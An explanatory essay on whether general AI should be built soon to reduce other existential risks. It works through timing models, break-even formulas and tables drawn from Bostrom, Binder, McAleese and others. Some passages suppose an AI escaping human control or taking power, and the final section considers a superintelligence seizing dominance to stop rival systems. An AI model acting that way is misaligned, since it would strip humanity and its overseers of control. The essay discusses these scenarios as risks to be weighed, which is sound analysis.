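# Whether General AI Must Be Built Soon to Reduce Other Existential Risks

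## Needing AI and needing it soon

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence, the extreme case, is AI that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, and writers often treat the two together. General AI might kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity if people lost control of it, but if it worked as intended, it might protect humanity from dangers unrelated to AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that it could help governments avoid wars, counter new bioweapons and foresee the results of decisions that affect the whole world.

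The dangers that matter most here are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys them, gave two examples short of extinction in an interview with Andy Fitch. One is a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild civilization. The other is a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes global power and nobody can ever escape it.

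Some people conclude that humanity should accept the dangers of general AI for the sake of its protection, and should do so now. Their argument goes like this:

1. Existential risks from other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, are serious.
2. General AI would greatly reduce those risks.
3. Nothing less than general AI would reduce them as much.
4. Therefore humanity should accept the risks of general AI and build it now.

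Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. The premises describe what general AI would do once it existed, but not how much harm a year's delay would do or how people could use that year. If researchers can use the time to make the AI less likely to destroy humanity, then deciding when to launch it requires weighing that benefit against the harm of waiting. To show that general AI should be built now, the argument also needs the premise that no later launch date would give humanity better odds than launching today. Premise 1 comes closest, but a risk that is serious over a century can be tiny over a single year.

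### Four claims about need

People can easily confuse at least four separate claims about needing AI: that humanity needs AI of some kind, that it needs general AI, that it needs general AI eventually, and that it needs general AI by a certain date. A person can accept any of the first three and reject the next.

Suppose the gravest danger is an engineered pandemic, and the weak point in humanity's defenses is the time it takes to design a vaccine. A program that only designs vaccines, and can do so in a day, might fix that weakness. Humanity would then need AI, but only narrow AI, built for a limited task and without broad autonomous ability. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, argued in a 2026 essay that the range of such safer designs may be quite large, and that they could in principle deliver many of the same benefits as more dangerous systems.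 But he guesses that the trade-offs will be more severe than advocates of this approach tend to hope.

Or suppose that nothing weaker than general AI would do. It might still not be worth launching at any date. Imagine that the nuclear powers slowly disarm, so that the chance of a war that ends civilization keeps shrinking and comes to 5% over the whole of the future. Only general AI could remove that last 5%. But imagine too that no amount of research can bring the chance of the AI itself destroying humanity below 20%. General AI would be the only complete protection available, and humanity would do better without it. (The figures are invented. The case depends on the danger fading, because a constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to near-certain catastrophe if it goes on long enough.)

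Natural hazards could give humanity a reason to build general AI eventually, but not by any particular date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Ord's estimate that total natural existential risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century, including about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids. Over millions of years this risk becomes serious, and superintelligence could help reduce it by devising protective technology or settling people beyond Earth. But a one-year delay adds only 0.0001% in natural risk, while by the paper's guess, a year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, ten thousand times as much. If asteroids and supervolcanoes were the only other threats, humanity would not need to hurry to build general AI.

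Suppose that by 2060 anyone with a modest laboratory could make a pathogen able to end civilization, and that only general AI could stop them. Humanity would then need general AI by 2060. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats this kind of case, in which another dangerous technology arrives before general AI, as the strongest reason to hurry. Yet a 2060 deadline is no reason to launch general AI decades earlier. If little else threatens humanity in the meantime, waiting adds little risk, and safety researchers should be given that time.

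### The risk of waiting and the risk of launching

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Background risk is the hazard rate from every cause other than the launch of general AI, for as long as general AI is absent. For the sake of argument, Carlsmith uses a round figure of 0.1% a year, which compounds to roughly 10% over a century. Much of the dispute about timing is over whether that figure is far too low.

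Launch risk is the probability that general AI causes an existential catastrophe if someone launches it on a given date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adopts Ord's estimate of about 10% for the risk from AI over this century, which already allows for a large effort to make AI safe. For a superintelligence launched in 2022, when the paper was written, it offers 50% as a very uncertain guess, because so little of that work had been done. People hope that waiting will lower the risk from 50% toward 10%. Safety progress is the rate at which research and institutions lower launch risk.

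Background risk and launch risk also behave differently over time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, which Ord more clearly calls a transition risk, comes from passing through a change. In a rocket launch, most of the danger lies in a few minutes of ascent. An extra month on the pad does not add to that danger, and may reduce it if engineers spend the time on inspections.

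State risk is therefore a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. Transition risk by itself is not a reason to hurry or to delay, since the right timing depends on how much better prepared people would be at a later date. In the case for building general AI soon, the world without it is a state risk and its launch is a transition risk.

Both halves of that picture are simplified. Some background risk comes from other transitions, such as the arrival of powerful synthetic biology, so it may not build up at a steady rate. Bostrom expects that superintelligence may arrive through many incremental advances and deployments, and he uses a single launch date to make the trade-off easier to see. Carlsmith adds that the years just after a safe superintelligence appears could still be dangerous in other ways, so launching might not end the background risk immediately.

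The three premises leave the date open. Suppose launch risk is 50% today and falls by one percentage point a year, and a successful launch ends all other existential risk. Launching today gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. If background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years carries about a 1% chance of catastrophe but lowers launch risk to 40%, so the overall chance of survival rises to about 59%. If background risk is 2% a year, the chance of catastrophe during the wait is 18%, and the overall chance of survival falls to about 49%. In both cases the other risks are serious, general AI removes them, and nothing else does. Yet in the first case humanity should wait at least ten years, and in the second, launching at once is slightly better than waiting ten years. The break-even point, at which waiting adds as much risk as it removes, lies between these two rates of background risk.

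### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares the decision whether to develop superintelligence to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising risk of death each day. With it, the patient faces a much higher risk of dying during the operation but, if all goes well, gains many years in better health. People who want to stop development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks that comparison is wrong because a player can stay safe by refusing to pull the trigger, while the patient is at risk either way.

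The surgery comparison is a good reply to anyone who treats a world without general AI as free of risk, but it does not show that the patient should have the operation today. A patient might sensibly postpone a risky operation if a safer method were on the way, and Bostrom lists the prospect of a more skillful surgeon among the things that should decide the date. So the comparison has the same gap as the numbered argument. The right time to operate depends on how fast the disease is advancing and how fast the surgeons are improving.

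How urgently we need AI depends on whether we consider the people now alive or humanity as a whole. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and everyone now alive can expect to die within decades. But those deaths are not an existential catastrophe, because humanity has continued despite them. Carlsmith compares an average person's risk of dying, about 0.75% a year, with his estimate of 0.1% a year for an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On his figures, humanity can wait longer for AI than its individual members can.

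Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* openly takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. Life expectancy therefore strongly affects its results, some of which favor launching even at very high risk. An impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people, would make existential risk the central concern instead. In a note published with the paper, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyze the timing from that view too, but left it for future work that "might never get done". He also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Anyone who cites the surgery comparison as a reason to hurry for the sake of humanity's survival is applying it to a question he did not analyze.

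In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply, Haggstrom finds this restriction hard to forgive. He writes that he cares about future generations and believes most people's preferences extend well beyond their own lifespan and well-being. He also objects on grounds of consent, because whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, while a heart patient decides only for himself or herself. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

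The point about consent seems right, and it limits the medical comparison. But it may not favor waiting in every case. Governments that held superintelligence back would also be deciding for billions of people, including some too old or too sick to wait. Haggstrom's objection is mostly about who has the right to decide when superintelligence is built, and estimates of risk can't settle that.

### How late is later?

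People who say "not yet" may have very different delays in mind. The shortest would last months, while developers test a finished system before releasing it. A delay of several years would let researchers try out safety methods and give governments time to write and enforce rules. Over a delay of decades, a new generation of researchers and officials could take charge. The last possibility is that general AI is never built.

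Never building general AI differs from delaying it for a long time because background risk accumulates. If that risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving one century but only about a 37% chance of surviving ten. Someone can therefore support a hundred-year delay but oppose permanent abstention, unless other means bring the background risk down.

The kind of delay also matters. A slowdown makes AI development slower, while a pause stops part of it for a time. Either could come before general AI exists or after developers have built it but not yet deployed it widely. Bostrom treats how quickly to reach general AI and how long to hold it back afterward as separate choices, and someone can favor moving quickly at one stage and slowly at the other.

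Four positions dominate the debate. Some people want to build soon, including accelerationists who, according to Semafor, dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Bostrom would go fast and then pause briefly, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Others would wait for years. Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for at least several years, and the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, recommends in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* that the United States and China delay it from 2030 to 2040. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban with no end date in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

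The accelerationists in Semafor's account do not need the numbered argument. If launch risk is already low, safety research can reduce it only a little, and the ordinary benefits of AI may be reason enough to go ahead. The argument from other existential risks is for people who take launch risk seriously but still want to build soon.

The two ends of the debate also disagree less than they seem to about superintelligence in the long run. Axios' *First look* (2026), an article on the AI Futures Project's plan, describes the group as believing that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as favoring superintelligence in the end, after a very long delay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that exceptionally intelligent, genetically engineered people could help the world through the transition.

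## A basic model of when to stop waiting

The example in which launch risk fell by one percentage point a year compared only two dates, today and ten years from now, so it could not show whether waiting five years or fifty would have been better than either. Finding the best date requires a rule that works for every date. The simplest one comes from a model that Binder published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. Bostrom calls it a "minimalist timing model" and derives nearly the same formula in his own paper.

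### The break-even condition

The basic model makes three assumptions. The yearly background risk, d, is constant. Humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time, and the launch either makes humanity safe forever or kills everyone. The only goal is to maximize the chance that humanity eventually becomes safe, so the years before the launch have no value of their own.

Start with the wait. If background risk takes away a fraction d of humanity's chance of survival each year, the chance of lasting t years is

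e^(−dt)

where e is the constant 2.718. With a background risk of 0.1% a year (d = 0.001) and a wait of 23 years, this comes to about 97.7%.

Then comes the launch. If p(t) is the launch risk in year t, the launch succeeds with probability 1 − p(t). Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so we multiply the two:

chance of coming through = e^(−dt) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor shrinks as humanity waits, and the second grows if safety research is working. Suppose humanity has survived to year t and is deciding whether to wait one more year. If it launches now, its chance of success is 1 − p. Waiting exposes that chance to every other danger in the world, which costs d × (1 − p). In return, p falls a little. So waiting pays as long as

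yearly fall in p > d × (1 − p)

The same condition follows from calculus. The slope of the chance of coming through is e^(−dt) × [yearly fall in p − d × (1 − p)], which is positive exactly when the yearly fall in p exceeds d × (1 − p). The two quantities are equal at the break-even point.

The model multiplies background risk by 1 − p, the chance that the launch succeeds, because a pandemic that ends humanity during the wait only makes a difference if the launch would otherwise have succeeded. When launch risk is 50%, the launch would have destroyed humanity anyway in half of those cases, so background risk counts half as much as it would if the launch were certain to succeed.

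This changes a rule of thumb in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, which is to speed AI up if background risk exceeds the yearly fall in launch risk, roughly 1%. At a launch risk of 50%, the correct threshold is 2%. That is why waiting made so little difference in the earlier example, where background risk was 2% a year. In the first year, waiting removes as much risk as it adds, and after that it adds slightly more than it removes.

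### From the condition to a date

To turn the condition into a date, we need to know how launch risk falls over time. Binder assumes that it falls exponentially at a rate r, so each year of work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If r is 10% and launch risk starts at 10%, the first year reduces it to about 9.05%, and each later year removes fewer percentage points than the one before.

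The yearly fall in p is then r × p. Setting r × p equal to d × (1 − p) and solving for p gives

break-even launch risk = d / (d + r)

Humanity should wait while launch risk is above this level and launch when it gets there. If launch risk starts at p₀, getting there takes

best wait = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (d + r) / d)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If launch risk starts at or below the break-even level, the best wait is zero. There is only one crossing to look for, because as p falls, r × p shrinks and d × (1 − p) grows. Once waiting has stopped paying, it never starts to pay again.

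In every row of this table, launch risk starts at 10%, so launching today gives humanity a 90% chance of coming through.

| Background risk (d), per year | Safety progress (r), per year | Break-even launch risk | Best wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.8% | 7 years | 91.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 1 year | 90.05% |
| 2% | 10% | 16.7% | launch now | 90% |
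| 0.1% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 38 years | 92.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 9.5 years | 90.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 33.3% | launch now | 90% |

If background risk is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, the first year of waiting cuts launch risk by nearly one percentage point, while background risk adds less than a tenth of a point to total risk. After 23 years, launch risk is down to 1%, and another year of waiting would add about as much risk as it removes, roughly a tenth of a point. By then humanity has run a 2.3% risk from other causes to lower launch risk by nine points.

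The break-even level rises with background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could become a rational gamble. A background risk of 0.5% a year is enough to make it one. Above about 1.1% a year, humanity should not wait at all. The AI still has a 10% chance of killing everyone in that case, but at a background risk of 2% a year, a ten-year wait would lower the overall chance of survival from 90% to 79%.

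Two rows have the same break-even level and the same final chance, although the wait is one year in one and nine and a half years in the other. This is because the break-even level depends only on the ratio of r to d. If background risk and safety progress both accumulate ten times more slowly, the wait is ten times as long, but the break-even level and the final chance don't change.

The best wait can therefore be long and still improve humanity's chances very little. With background risk at 0.1% and safety progress at 1%, waiting nine and a half years improves them by 0.05 percentage points. On those figures, launching today and waiting a decade give almost the same odds, so any modest consideration from outside the model should settle the choice. With safety progress at 10%, the best wait improves humanity's chances by almost seven percentage points.

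The best time to stop waiting depends on how fast launch risk falls at first and on whether that pace holds. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that progress is roughly linear, so that fifty years would bring launch risk from 50% down to zero. If background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should then wait the full fifty years, which gives it a 95% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. But the paper also expects that if safety research has diminishing returns, a year of waiting will at some point add more risk than it removes. If launch risk instead falls exponentially from 50%, also losing one point in the first year, the best wait is 118 years and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 85%. Diminishing returns therefore mean that humanity should stop waiting while some launch risk remains, but not necessarily that it should stop sooner.

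### A ten-year comparison

Denkenberger (2025) makes a rougher version of this comparison, without calculus, in a comment on a forum poll about whether to slow AI down (*Polls on De/Accelerating AI*). Suppose background risk is 0.1% a year and developing AI now would carry a 10% existential risk. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of background risk, so humanity should delay if a decade of work could bring the risk from AI below 9%, and otherwise it should not.

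The exact threshold is about 9.1%, because of the factor 1 − p. This small difference can change the result. If safety progress is 1% a year, launch risk after ten years is 9.05%, which fails Denkenberger's test but narrowly passes the exact one. The result is this sensitive only because the choice makes so little difference in that case.

On Denkenberger's starting figures, waiting ten years is worthwhile if research removes at least about a tenth of the launch risk in that time. At the 10% rate Binder used, it would remove almost two-thirds. Launching now is therefore the better choice on these figures only if a decade of safety work would achieve very little.

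But the test covers only one length of delay, so a ten-year wait can be better than launching today and still be too short or too long. The test also assumes that background risk stays constant, while Denkenberger expects the dangers of nuclear war and pandemics to grow in the years before superintelligence arrives.

### Why slow safety progress favors an early launch

Slower safety progress calls for a longer wait, but only up to a point. With background risk at 0.1% and launch risk starting at 10%, the best wait is about eight years if safety progress is 50% a year, because researchers soon finish most of the work. At 10% a year, the best wait is 23 years. It is longest, about 38 years, when progress is around 2.5% a year. With slower progress than that, the best wait shortens quickly, and below 0.9% a year humanity should launch at once.

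Waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces launch risk by more than the risk it adds from other causes. If research cut launch risk by only 0.2% of its remaining level each year, lowering it from 10% to 5% would take almost 350 years. Over that time, other causes would have a 29% chance of ending humanity. Launching today at 10% risk is better than running a 29% risk to lower launch risk by five percentage points. Bostrom measures outcomes in years of life for people now living and finds the same pattern. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch, while progress in between favors the longest waits.

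This result holds only if safety progress will stay slow, because the break-even condition compares launching now with waiting just one more year. Suppose research will achieve nothing for ten years, and then new tools will cut launch risk from 10% to 2%. Waiting one year would not make launch any safer, so the condition favors launching today, with a 90% chance of survival. If humanity waits the full ten years, its chance is 97%. Someone who proposes launching because safety research has stalled needs a reason to think that it will not recover.

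People can also change r. In the table, raising r from 0.2% to 10% increases humanity's best chance from 90% to 96.7%. When safety progress is slow, spending more on it may do far more good than launching earlier or later.

### Why a constant risk makes launching right eventually

Binder also shows that if background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the AI is. Waiting can at best bring launch risk down to zero, so it is worth doing only while humanity's chance of surviving the wait is higher than its chance of surviving a launch today. That puts a ceiling on the delay:

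longest sensible wait = (1/d) × ln(1 / (1 − p₀))

With background risk at 0.1% a year, the ceiling on the wait is about 105 years if launch risk today is 10%, about 690 years if it is 50%, and about 4,600 years if it is 99%. The best wait is usually much shorter. If launch risk is 90% and no research can lower it, humanity should, in this model, launch at once and accept a 10% chance of survival.

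Most people would find that hard to accept, and they can reject it by denying one of two assumptions. The first is that background risk goes on forever unless general AI removes it. If that is true, humanity has no chance of surviving indefinitely without launching, so even a launch with terrible odds is better. But background risk may fade, as in the earlier case of slow nuclear disarmament, and humanity may then do better by never launching.

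The second assumption is that life before the launch has no value. A humanity that flourishes for ten thousand years without superintelligence and then dies out scores the same as one that dies out tomorrow. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about a thousand more years. If those years count, giving them up for a 10% chance of success makes sense only if success is worth more than ten thousand such years. Binder assumes it is worth vastly more. Someone who expects superintelligence to open up a future of millions of years might agree, but this is a value judgment that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

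"Eventually" could also mean a very long time. If asteroids were the only other danger, at one in a million per century, and launching today carried a 50% risk, the upper limit on waiting would be about 69 million years. The result therefore supports launching general AI this decade only if background risk is high compared with safety progress.

### What the model leaves out

Binder's formula assumes that every number in it is known. If people have to fix a launch date in advance, being unsure only about today's launch risk doesn't change the best date, because they can use their average estimate. Uncertainty about safety progress makes the best wait shorter. Suppose progress is equally likely to be 0.2% or 19.8% a year, an average of 10%, as in the table's first row. If progress is fast, most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first decade or so. Waiting is a mistake from the start if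 progress is slow. The best wait to fix in advance is therefore about 12 years, compared with 23 when progress is certain to be 10%.

Uncertainty about background risk makes the optimal wait longer, because if the world has lasted for decades, background risk was probably at the lower end of the estimates.

The uncertainty about safety progress is the more troubling of these because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, as the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. People also don't have to fix the date in advance. The early part of a wait becomes more valuable if they can learn along the way how research is going.

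Background risk may change. If it is going to rise, humanity should stop waiting sooner, and if it is going to fall, humanity can wait longer. A launch may also leave some of the danger in place, which makes hurrying less worthwhile. Bostrom's formula allows for this, although he applies it to the death rates of individuals:

best wait = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ is the risk after it succeeds. As m₁ approaches zero, the formula becomes Binder's. If we use existential risk instead of individual deaths, and the launch removes only half of a 0.1% background risk, the best wait at 10% safety progress rises from 23 years to 30.

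AI itself can be dangerous during the wait. Binder's background risk comes from sources other than AI, but powerful AI systems may already be running when a pause begins. In Gan's version of the break-even condition for this case, a month of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the dangers still ahead by more than the risk from the AI already in use.

His scenario covers the 18 months between AI that automates coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and he takes its main risk figures from the AI Futures Project. At the start, a month's pause removes about fifty times as much risk as it adds. By month 16, it adds more than it removes, because the systems already in use are so dangerous and so little capability growth remains. Accounting for the risk that a pause adds shortens the best wait, slightly if the pause starts early and a great deal if it starts late.

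The model also has only one decision-maker. Adding others does not change the best date for humanity, but it makes an earlier launch more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model in which three competing laboratories would take 18 months to get through the same period, compared with 69 months under a common rule on their research. The chance of catastrophe would be 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. The laboratories go faster because each wants to win and counts only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe.

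Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find similar pressures in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, once there are enough competitors, firms race even though reaching general AI has a negative expected value for them. A country or company that cares mainly about its own survival may also accept a higher launch risk than humanity should.

Competition also weakens the case for waiting alone. If one laboratory holds back and its rivals launch anyway, the delay gives the world less time for safety research than the simple model implies. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when the risk is high enough, each of two firms would want to stop if and only if the other stopped too. So the waits in the table are targets for a group that can act together, not for a single laboratory.

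Finally, the model has only two endings, complete success and extinction. Successful launches could differ greatly in how good they are, and time may improve them, for example by letting governments agree on how to share power and wealth. If a year of preparation raises the value of success by a fraction g, waiting pays as long as

(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) + g > d

If background risk is 0.1% a year and waiting improves the eventual outcome by more than 0.1% a year, that improvement alone justifies waiting, even if launch risk has stopped falling. If waiting made the outcome worse, perhaps by letting a dictatorship take the lead, g would be negative and the wait should be shorter.

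Failures also differ in severity. Some launches might produce a future worse than extinction, and humanity should wait longer if more preparation can prevent that. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, which gives anyone who values the survivors' lives a little less reason to wait. A disaster during the wait could also do lasting harm without ending humanity. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that a war between great powers could make cooperation harder and so raise the risk from AI. Launch risk can therefore rise during a delay, and a year of waiting that carries a serious chance of such a war is worth less than the formula implies.

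## How much background risk AI would remove

In the basic model, a successful launch ends all danger. Suppose instead that background risk is 0.5% a year, with 0.2 percentage points from engineered pandemics and 0.3 from war between great powers, and that general AI could eliminate the pandemic risk but not the risk of war. Launching a year later would then add a year of pandemic risk but would not change the risk of war, so only the 0.2 points are a reason to launch sooner.

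### Subtracting the risk that remains

Call the hazard rate before the launch d₀ and the rate after a successful launch d₁. If some risk always remains, humanity can't survive forever, so the goal has to change slightly. Let it be the best possible chance of surviving to some distant year T. Humanity faces d₀ for the t years before the launch and d₁ for the T − t years after it:

chance of reaching T = e^(−d₀t) × (1 − p(t)) × e^(−d₁(T − t))

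= e^(−d₁T) × e^(−(d₀ − d₁)t) × (1 − p(t))

The factor e^(−d₁T) is the same for every launch date, so it can't affect the choice. The rest is the basic model with d₀ − d₁ in place of d. Waiting therefore pays as long as

yearly fall in p > (d₀ − d₁) × (1 − p)

In the example, d₀ − d₁ is 0.2%. If launch risk starts at 10% and safety progress is 10% a year, the best wait is about 16 years. Someone who counted the whole 0.5% would launch after seven years, which is nine years too early.

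Bostrom's formula for individual deaths contains the same subtraction, but it makes little difference there because he assumes that a successful launch would cut a person's yearly risk of death from 2.5% to 0.07%. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming that existential risk would fall by 97%.

Background risk might even rise after a successful launch. Carlsmith thinks superintelligence could greatly lower the other existential risks but notes that it could also create new threats. If d₁ were higher than d₀, humanity would be less safe after a successful launch than before it, and the other existential risks would be no reason to launch at any date.

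Some new threats might come only once, in the upheaval after the launch. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls for early preparation, but it considers the objection that many of the challenges it lists will arise only after superintelligence exists, so people can leave them to an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence is one that pursues the goals people intended. Humanity would face these challenges whenever it launched superintelligence, so a delay doesn't add to them. They don't affect the choice of date if an aligned superintelligence would handle them well, but if people need to prepare for them beforehand, they count as launch risk and are a reason to wait.

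### From a century to a year

Most published estimates of existential risk cover a century, but the break-even condition needs a yearly rate. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of a catastrophe within 100 years is R = 1 − e^(−100d), and solving for d gives

d = −ln(1 − R) / 100

A risk of 10% a century is therefore about 0.105% a year. Dividing by 100 gives 0.1%, which is close enough. The shortcut fails for larger risks because humanity may not survive to face the danger in later years. A 50% risk per century is 0.69% a year, and a 90% risk is 2.3%. Gan uses the same conversion for shorter periods. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, but the probability of catastrophe in that year is about 11%.

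The estimate also has to describe a world in which no general AI arrives, which is different from estimating the risk from causes other than AI. Carlsmith reaches his 10% a century by rounding up Ord's estimate of non-AI risk, which he puts at about 6%. But someone forecasting non-AI risk over the next hundred years may expect general AI to arrive in that time and remove some of it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 6% chance that something other than AI will end humanity this century, but also expects AI to end all such dangers after fifty years. All of the 6% risk is then in the first fifty years, so the yearly rate is 0.12%, twice what the formula for a full century would give. At that rate, the risk over a century without AI would be almost 12%. Carlsmith's rounding up looks about right on that assumption.

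Forecasts can also overstate the risk of waiting. For example, a forecast of pandemic risk may include attacks by terrorists who get help from advanced AI, and those attacks would be less likely if a pause kept that AI from existing.

### When protection comes late

A successful launch of general AI might not make humanity safe immediately. General AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and distribute it to billions of people. Bostrom similarly expects medical advances from AI just short of general AI to need long clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world.

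If background risk is constant, this lag doesn't change how much risk a delay adds. With a ten-year lag, launching in 2031 instead of 2030 moves protection from 2040 to 2041, which adds one year of background risk, just as it would without the lag. Humanity has to survive t + L years instead of t, where L is the lag, so its chance of surviving becomes e^(−dL) × e^(−dt). The first factor is the same for every launch date, so the lag doesn't change the best date. At 0.1% a year, a ten-year lag lowers humanity's chance of surviving by about 1%.

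The same goes for the dangerous years that Carlsmith thinks could follow a safe launch. If those years would be equally dangerous whenever humanity launched, they worsen humanity's prospects but don't strengthen or weaken the case for delay. They are a reason to wait only if people could use the delay to make those years safer.

A lag does matter if background risk is rising. In the example, a year's delay adds background risk from 2040, not 2030. Suppose background risk is 0.1% in 2030 and will be 0.5% in 2040. Suppose also that launch risk is 10%, and that another year of research would lower it by 0.3 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the 2030 rate would estimate that waiting adds 0.09 points of risk and decide to wait. Waiting would actually add about 0.45 points, which is more than the research would remove. If background risk were falling, a lag would reduce the risk added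 by the delay.

### McAleese's comparison

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese compares launch risk with each kind of background risk in turn. His starting guess for launch risk is 50%, which is between Ord's 10% and the 90% or more that McAleese thinks possible if nobody had done any safety work. He assumes that research lowers this risk by one percentage point a year, and he takes his estimates of the other risks from Ord.

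| Source of risk | Risk per century | Yearly rate | McAleese's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 0.01% | 0.0001% | Delay |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.3% | 0.003% | Delay |
| Engineered pandemics and other risks from future technology | 8% | 0.09% | Depends on their size and whether they are growing |

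The first two rows are state risks, and together they come to about 0.003% a year. A year of safety research removes roughly 300 times that much risk, so if these were the only other dangers, humanity should delay building general AI. McAleese thinks it could delay by a thousand years without much state risk building up. At 0.003% a year, a thousand years would add about 3%.

The third row contains transition risks from technologies other than AI. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 from a group of other human-made risks. If these risks are independent, their combined probability is about 8%, which McAleese compares with Ord's 10% for AI. He concludes that building AI sooner might lower total risk if these other risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing, but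 that delay would lower it if they are fairly low or shrinking.

One argument for building general AI soon is that, if it works, it can help people through the arrival of advanced synthetic biology and nanotechnology. If those technologies come first, people have to face them without AI's help and then face the risks of AI as well. McAleese replies that bringing AI forward leaves less time for safety research, which could cancel the benefit or raise total risk. Because AI is probably the largest transition risk, he thinks one more year of delay might still be worthwhile, though he would not extend this to hundreds of years.

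In the third row, the best launch date depends on how much each risk changes when the launch moves by a year, not on how 8% compares with 10%, since both are totals for a century. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.09% a year. McAleese expects a year of research to cut launch risk by one percentage point, about eleven times as much. At a launch risk of 50%, background risk counts only half, so the ratio is more than twenty. McAleese could therefore have recommended a delay here too, based on his own numbers.

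His caution makes more sense if the risk isn't spread evenly. Suppose the whole 8% falls in 2045, when some new technology spreads around the world. Delaying the launch from 2030 to 2040 then adds no background risk. Delaying it from 2044 to 2046 exposes humanity to the full 8%, while the two extra years of research lower launch risk by two points. In that case the average yearly rate is a poor guide, and people need to know when the dangerous technology will arrive.

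It is also unclear how much of the 8% general AI would remove. More than half of that risk comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a review that found both figures surprisingly high, "other" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. General AI might well help people control nanotechnology, but it might also help a dictator stay in power forever.

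General AI may be most useful against unforeseen risks, because nobody can build a narrow tool against a danger nobody has thought of. For the same reason, nobody can estimate how much of that danger general AI would remove. If it removed only the risk from engineered pandemics, d₀ − d₁ would be about 0.03% a year, less than half the value implied by the third row.

### Two weak assumptions

McAleese gives little support for his assumption that launch risk falls steadily. He expects safety research to have diminishing returns, but guesses that a growing number of researchers, and work that becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, will make up for this. He adds that even if progress is uneven, it will be linear on average.

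That last step doesn't help, because the fall in risk in any one year can be very different from the average over fifty years. Suppose launch risk starts at 50% and halves every ten years. After fifty years it is 1.6%, an average fall of about one point a year. But it falls by 3.3 points in the first year and only 0.1 in the fiftieth. Lowering launch risk from 2% to 1% would probably be harder than lowering it from 50% to 49%, and the research field would have to grow very quickly to keep the pace constant.

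If launch risk falls faster in the early years, McAleese's figures understate the case for waiting now and overstate the case for a very long wait. If background risk is 0.3% a year and AI would remove all of it, a steady fall in launch risk of one percentage point a year would justify waiting the full fifty years. If launch risk instead halves every ten years, the best wait is 36 years.

McAleese also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risk. He reasons that, by definition, it would not be a danger itself and would be capable enough to remove every other danger. But even an AI with that ability might not remove them, because governments might ignore its advice, or regard it as a threat to their power and go to war over it, especially if it were only somewhat more capable than people.

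Someone might also build a second, unaligned superintelligence. McAleese considers that risk low, because the first one could become the dominant power or take decisive action to stop its rivals. The complete protection he envisions therefore seems to depend on an AI that has enormous power and uses it. An AI that only gave advice would leave more risk.

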